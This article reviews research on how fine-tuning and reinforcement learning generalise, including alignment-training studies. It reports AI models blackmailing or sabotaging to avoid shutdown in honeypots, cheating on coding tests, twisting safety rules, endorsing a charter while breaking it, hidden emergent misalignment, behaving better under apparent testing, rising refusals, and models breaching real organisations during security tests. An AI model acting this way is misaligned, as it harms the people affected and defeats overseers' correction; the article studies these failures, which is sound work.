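Training on the poor human solutions did lasting damage to the model's coding ability, even though the problems were just as varied. Training on Countdown improved both mathematics and coding more than training on varied problems without the reasoning did. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general procedures, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. A narrow range of problems can teach these procedures if the solutions demonstrate them. But training on Countdown made the model slightly worse at following instructions.

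The model also has to be capable enough to benefit. When trained on the same long solutions, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 58.9% to 56.2% in math and from 9.1% to 7.0% in coding. At the end of training, its answers to math problems were still about three times as long as the 14-billion-weight model's. Ren and colleagues think that small models copy the length of the reasoning without learning how to use it.

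The training that improved reasoning also made the model less safe. On a set of harmful requests, the 14-billion-weight model gave a fully harmful answer 20.0% of the time before training and 53.7% afterwards. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning gave a rate of 23.3%. After training on long reasoning, the model's reasoning often included a justification for a harmful answer, such as that it was "for educational purposes". A program that looked for such justifications found them in 6.3% of responses before training and 67.3% afterwards.

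Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist until it found a solution, and that it treated its tendency to refuse as an obstacle. Mathematical problems contain no requests that a model should refuse, so training on them, however varied they are, cannot teach the model when to stop persisting.

### Giving SFT as many solutions as RL

A common form of RL for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several attempts at each question. Each attempt gets a reward r, and GRPO calculates its advantage from the other attempts at the same question:

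A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight attempts are correct, and correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. SFT usually trains on one correct solution per question, so RL trains on a wider range of solutions even when both methods use the same questions.

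Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, removed this difference step by step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

| SFT training set | Examples | Performance on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per question | About 15,000 | Below RL |
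| As many correct solutions as RL found | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| As many attempts as RL made, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | Similar to RL or better |

The wrong attempts may have helped because they still contained useful steps. Yu and colleagues likewise found that models learned almost as much from solutions with wrong final answers as from correct ones.

To see what the larger sets added, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution. The labels included 138 methods, a few common and many rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, so larger datasets cover more methods almost by definition. A method used in 0.3% of solutions would appear 45 times among 15,000 solutions and 360 times among 120,000. Better evidence comes from the test answers, where models trained on larger sets used rare methods more often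 and solved more questions with them.

The source of the solutions mattered too. The best large set took 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger Qwen model, and SFT on this mixture did better than RL. This shows that SFT can match RL when it gets a similar variety of solutions. But most of these solutions came from the RL-trained model, so SFT might not have done as well without RL.

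Ren and colleagues also compared the two methods on the same questions, with the same starting model and number of updates. SFT scored 55.1% on coding, compared with 44.0% for the better of two GRPO runs. But the SFT model was trained on a larger model's solutions, and they did not match total compute. They warn that this result does not show that SFT is better in general.

None of these comparisons uses equally varied prompts and solutions for both methods while keeping the SFT data independent of RL. Chu and colleagues used the same rule to train models with both methods, but only the RL models got feedback from a verifier. Hou and colleagues come closest to a fair test, and in their experiment RL's advantage disappeared. The evidence so far suggests that RL's main advantage is that it produces its own varied solutions, whereas a developer using SFT has to collect them.

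Developers often use SFT first and then RL, but researchers disagree about this order. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, some studies find that SFT makes later RL less effective, while others find that it helps mainly when the starting model is weak. Other methods have been reported to outperform this sequence, but one study traced some of those gains to bugs in the training software. After its researchers fixed the bugs, SFT followed by RL gave the best results.

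### New environments for language-model agents

RL trains language-model agents by rewarding them for completing tasks in an environment, such as a web shop, a game or a set of software tools. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts in the same environment, adding tasks that follow the same rules, or building environments with new rules.

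In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between generalization to new tasks and generalization to new environments. They used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter agent in one of five environments, then tested it in all five.

| Training environment | Change there, in points | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +58 | +5 |
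| SearchQA (questions answered by web search) | +15 | +6 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47 | +7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65 | +3 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +22 | −3 |

Training helped the agent with harder tasks in the same environment but hardly helped it in unfamiliar ones. In the shopping environment, training on easy tasks alone raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. After training in BabyAI, however, its shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The hard shopping tasks used the same actions and page layouts as the easy ones, whereas a new environment changes what the agent sees and can do.

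Xi and colleagues also report better overall results from training on a mixture of environments. This shows that an agent can learn several environments together, but not that it can succeed in an environment outside the mixture.

The choice of environment also matters. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) likewise found that RL in one environment often lowered success in others. In one comparison, agents trained on simulated science experiments kept their other abilities best, closely followed by agents trained on Sokoban. The study links this to how much planning an environment requires.

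*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares two RL runs on a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, each using 20,000 programming problems. One run used a single type of problem. The other used four types, each treated as a separate environment, such as writing a program from examples or predicting a program's output. The run with four types did better on two mathematical benchmarks, although the training data included no mathematics. RL therefore benefited from more types of problem even with fewer of each, as SFT did in the instruction-tuning experiments.

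*EnvFactory* (2026) varied the number of environments more directly, training three sizes of Qwen model to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 simulated environments. It then tested them on unfamiliar tasks that required several exchanges with a user. Performance improved with more environments, but the gain was larger from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The researchers interpret this as diminishing returns, perhaps because the later environments resembled the earlier ones.

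That comparison is misleading because one step adds 25 environments and the other only ten. Even if every environment helped equally, the first gain would be two and a half times as large as the second. The training also combined SFT with RL, so the results do not show how many environments RL needs by itself. In the regression experiments, the threshold was found by doubling the number of tasks many times, whereas going from 50 environments to 85 is less than one doubling. A range this narrow could easily miss a similar threshold for agents.

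## Does varied alignment training teach the principle behind the behaviour?

Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, for example by being honest and accepting human oversight. It is harder to check whether a model follows such rules than whether it has solved a mathematical problem, which a program can verify. Developers can also demonstrate the intended behaviour in only a limited number of situations. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer during training may have learned a principle about coercion, or only how to respond to that kind of scenario.

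In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published experiments on how far alignment training generalises beyond its examples. Both found that varied prompts did little by themselves, and that most of the benefit depended on which responses the training encouraged.

### Advice that worked better than practice on the test

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads a company's emails, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and finds information it could use to blackmail him. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they offer the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

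Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame a gap in coverage for most of these failures. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, but in the honeypots the model acts on its own with tools. They suggest that where safety training has such a gap, a model falls back on its pretraining prior, which is shaped partly by science fiction about AI. Claude Sonnet 4 did misbehave more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also cites evidence that models revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining.

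Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took the harmful action in three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with good behaviour and ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
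| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The roughly 10,000 transcripts in the second row closely resembled the test, and the model behaved well in every one, yet training on them removed only a third of the harmful actions. To get better responses, the researchers had the model write new ones with instructions to, for example, be open about uncertainty and respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses also avoided the harmful action, but they more often discussed the ethical reasons for avoiding it.

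Including reasons in the training text may help because they distinguish between motives that lead to the same action. A model might leave a rival system alone because it objects to sabotage, or because it has never considered sabotage. Text that contains only the action is consistent with both explanations, but a model that has not learned the objection will be worse at predicting text that also explains why sabotage would be wrong.

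In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automatic defences act without human approval. Although the model never has to decide whether to do something harmful itself, 3 million tokens of this data worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of honeypot data.

The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on honeypots reduced harmful actions in the honeypots but not on the audit. They consider this a risk because developers lose a warning sign while the problem remains. They also point to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. It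 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4.

Another result makes it doubtful that the advice data worked because they were varied or unlike the test. To create the data, the researchers had Claude write scenarios based on parts of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. Claude then revised each prompt, wrote a response, and rewrote the response to fit the constitution better. When the researchers skipped the prompt revision, the rate of harmful actions was 2%, about the same as with it, but when they skipped the response rewriting, the rate was 19%, close to the 22% before any training.

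The same range of dilemmas therefore helped very little without good responses. The advice and honeypot datasets also differed in how the researchers produced the responses, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from the type of scenario. To find out, they would have to produce responses to both sets of prompts in the same way.

### Tools that the model never uses

A separate experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* tests diversity more directly, because the researchers left the users' requests unchanged. They used RL to train a model initialized from Sonnet 4's base model. The original training environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with at most a short system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message).

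The researchers then gave some environments longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present. Mixing these environments with the originals made the model improve faster on the honeypots.

The environments with tools may have helped rule out the procedure "behave safely in chats without tools", because they contradict it even if the model has no reason to use the tools.

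The benefit was modest, however. Kutasov and colleagues call it "small but significant" in their results, although they claim in their introduction that the change "substantially" reduced misalignment. They also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have caused the improvement. Some of the new system prompts described situations where helping with a harmful request might seem acceptable, which made the task harder as well as more varied.

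The new environments also resembled the honeypots more closely, since the honeypots include tools. The gain may have come from covering tools rather than from diversity in general. Comparing this with an equal amount of variation in a feature the honeypots do not share, such as the language of the request, could help separate the two explanations.

### Identical examples, two different values

Alignment examples often fit several principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show this with fine-tuning data that expresses preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. This preference could come from valuing affordable things or American things, or it could be only about cheese.

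Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of documents. One set explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. This stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, is called midtraining. A "model spec" is a document that describes how a model should behave.

After both copies were trained on the same cheese data, the first preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second agreed more often with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences expressed the values less strongly, so the full effect needed both stages.

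The fine-tuning examples were identical, so the experiment isolates the role of the prior. An example consistent with only one of the possible values would have shown the model which value the developer intended.

| Preference | Valuing affordability | Valuing America |
|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese over Brie | fits | fits |
| A cheap imported cheese over an expensive American one | fits | does not fit |

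Li and colleagues also tested how midtraining affects harmful actions by agents. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained two Qwen models on documents about this spec and then fine-tuned them on simple conversations, each with a single reply. They tested the models in a quite different setting, where the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could take harmful actions to prevent this.

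| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also reduced the number of fine-tuning conversations the models needed. When the conversations had no written reasoning, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times as many without midtraining to reach similar results, and Qwen3 needed about 60 times as many. These ratios do not count the 41 million tokens of midtraining documents. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 almost stopped taking harmful actions even without midtraining, so midtraining mattered less as the fine-tuning data grew.

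Li and colleagues then asked whether it is better to explain a rule or to add more detailed rules. They expanded a five-rule spec each way, keeping the two longer versions equal in length. Both versions reduced harmful actions, but they differed more in how often the models twisted a safety rule to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Twisted a rule, Qwen2.5 | Twisted a rule, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
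| Five rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Adding subrules extends coverage by specifying what to do in more cases. Explanations don't directly cover more cases, but they make some readings of a rule less plausible. Explanations did better on this measure, though the results come from two related models and one type of test.

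### A few examples against the principle

A developer cannot be sure that every fine-tuning example fits the intended principle. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a few examples do not. In their fictional setting, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can choose the cheapest crew, or it can follow a charter that bases the choice on factors such as skill and how many voyages a crew has already had, but never on price.

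The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed one of these two principles. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both principles gave the same answer. In some versions, they replaced 164 of these, or 2%, with assignments that fitted only the other principle. They tested the model on assignments where the two principles gave different answers.

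| Principle in the documents | Fine-tuning assignments | Choices that follow the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All fit both principles | 90% |
| Charter | 2% fit only the cheapest crew | 13% |
| Cheapest crew | All fit both principles | 92% |
| Cheapest crew | 2% fit only the charter | 46% |

Baines and colleagues conclude that the effects of midtraining are brittle, but the altered dataset no longer fits both principles. If the 164 examples favour the cheapest crew, a model that always chooses the cheapest crew gets all 8,192 right, while a model that follows the charter gets 164 wrong. The model has mostly learned the principle that fits all the data. Similarly, moving the coin in the same share of levels, about 2%, made CoinRun agents much less likely to miss it.

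The result still matters for developers, because their data will contain mistakes. If those mistakes all favour the same rival principle and the remaining examples do not contradict it, a few mistakes may be enough to teach the model that principle. Examples in which following the intended principle means giving something up should offer some protection. But when 10% of assignments favoured one principle, 10% favoured the other and 80% fitted both, each set of documents had less effect.

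After training on the 2% that favoured the cheapest crew, the model usually broke the charter when assigning crews, but it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also asked whether a model would follow parts of a principle that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The documents explained seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence to the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, but raised that of a Gemma model with 27 billion weights only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller still when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. In a second setting, with an invented programming language, the models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning continued.

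The documents had less influence under RL than under SFT. In a Gemma model that answered without writing out its reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points under SFT but only 8 under RL. Models that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Most of these experiments used a single random seed, and the main setting is much simpler than real alignment problems. Baines and colleagues also expect that large developers have better methods than the public ones they used. Still, their results make it hard to claim that a model that has read about a principle will apply it in cases where it has seen no demonstrations.

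### How long a changed prior lasts

A few months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a negative result for a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of stories, articles and other documents in which AI systems behave well, and another on documents in which they behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

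The documents had the expected effect on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. In other chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour performed about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests with agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. Training on documents about alignment of any kind may have helped in chats by making the subject more prominent, but the particular behaviour they described seemed to matter little.

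Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement in alignment lasted through later RL. To keep the documents varied, they started with about a hundred types, such as podcast transcripts, and divided these into several thousand subtypes. Larger collections worked better, up to about 350 million tokens.

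The two companies' document collections were similar in size, so the number of tokens cannot explain their different results. Anthropic's documents explained a set of values in many formats, whereas OpenAI's centred on fictional AIs choosing between a good and a bad action. Anthropic also followed the documents with RL that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and neither company varied them one at a time.

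### Rewarding good behaviour in 5% of the data

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks. A language model generated conversations that tested these traits in 12 domains, including health, law, engineering and creative writing. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the response.

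In one example, a user asks for a plan to brighten the lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, which would require a software update. A good response avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic change, looks for a safer alternative, and limits any update to a few robots that can be restored. A response that simply refused or obeyed would not earn full marks under the scoring criteria.

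The researchers replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture with the same compute. The new model did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations that other people had built or that used different formats. It did significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

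To test transfer between domains, they trained a model whose 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. In one of these, the model faces coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, and its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Another model, trained without any health or science conversations, still improved on health evaluations.

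These results show that the training does not need to cover every domain in the tests. They leave open whether twelve domains work better than one, because the two models' averages come from different sets of evaluations. If training rewards admitting uncertainty in a conversation about medication and in one about warehouse robots, the second domain may add little. The number of traits could matter more, but Jagadeesh and colleagues did not vary it.

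A control experiment separated the effect of the conversations from that of the reward. The control model was trained on the same conversations from all the domains, but its reward measured general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model with the original reward improved significantly on seven. As in Anthropic's experiment with rewritten responses, varied prompts alone made almost no difference.

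Some of the improvement came from the new model refusing more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models on questions that both had answered. The new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 11 points on average. But seven of the 20 measured the traits it had been trained on. On the other 13, the average gain was about 6 points, and the gain was close to zero on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning.

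It is also unclear how unfamiliar the evaluations were. A test of cheating in code differs in subject from a conversation about medicine, but both may depend on honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a few broad traits may influence many kinds of aligned behaviour. Their evidence from 13 OpenAI models only partly supports this suggestion. Scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.11, which was higher than chance but far lower than expected if they all measured a single trait.

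### Why narrow data can have wide effects

Narrow training can also spread bad behaviour. The best-known example is what Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights.

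Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational control is particularly informative because it kept the insecure code but changed what that code implied about the model's intentions. A hidden security flaw in reply to an ordinary request for help fits a narrow habit of writing bad code, but it also fits a general willingness to harm users. Insecure code that the user asked for gives no sign of bad intentions.

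A model's prior may make a general willingness to harm easier to learn than the narrow habit of writing insecure code. One theory is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning makes some of them more prominent. The model could then fit the insecure code by shifting towards a malicious character, which may be a smaller change than learning to be harmful only when writing code. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite research in which strengthening a model's internal features for toxic characters increased misaligned behaviour.

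Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found more evidence that the prior matters. They could use a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but none produced a much better aligned model with a similar training loss.

Variety still matters within a narrow subject. Betley and colleagues found that, for the same number of training steps, models trained on fewer distinct examples of insecure code became less misaligned, perhaps because they memorised the smaller sets. Diversity can therefore strengthen whichever procedure the data and the prior favour, including a harmful one. Qin and colleagues saw something similar in question formation, where training on more sentence structures could make a model settle firmly on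 the wrong rule.

Training on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 49 datasets from this research, in 19 domains including medical advice, mathematics and sports. Earlier papers had reported the effect for 41 of them. Researchers chose many of these datasets to produce or study misalignment, so most narrow datasets may not have such wide effects.

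Later training on good behaviour may hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. With a system prompt about coding, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time, but that was about ten times as often as without the prompt. Ordinary tests would probably have missed this misalignment. The later conversations apparently taught the model to behave well in most contexts but did not fully cover the one in which it had learned to behave badly.

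Jagadeesh and colleagues found that RL on beneficial traits might make a model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice and then tested them on questions outside medicine. On a general test of misalignment, the score fell by 0.08 for the model trained on beneficial traits and by 0.36 for the model without RL. But because the comparison model had no RL, the protection may come from RL in general rather than from the traits.

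### What the developers' tests leave open

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own models, partly with evaluations that outsiders cannot run. Their reports include unfavourable results, such as the rise in refusals and the failure of OpenAI's midtraining experiment, but outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments with the same models and data.

Models may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. To reduce this problem, Jagadeesh and colleagues based 16 of their 53 evaluations on real user data. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 14 of the 16, but its average gain on them was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53. This suggests that developers should not expect a 9.1-point gain in ordinary use. It doesn't prove that the artificial tests exaggerate the benefit, because the evaluations differ in other ways too.

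Kutasov and colleagues conclude that diverse alignment data are crucial, partly because documents, advice and varied RL environments each improved results further. But each of these also added good responses, explanations or more training. Only the experiment with unused tools made the environments more varied while keeping the users' requests fixed, and its effect was small, so the case for diversity by itself is weaker than the case for teaching reasons.

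The honeypots cover only a few situations. Claude Opus 4.5 never took the harmful action in Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, and Anthropic has used the new training methods on every production model since. Yet in July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during security tests. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs.

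These incidents differ from blackmail because the models were asked to break into computers and, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, wrongly assumed that they were still in a simulation. A model could have learned that attacking real organisations is wrong and still have made this mistake. To prevent it, training would also have to teach models to check whether a target is real and to stop when they cannot tell. A low rate of harmful actions in honeypots does not show whether a model has learned to do this.
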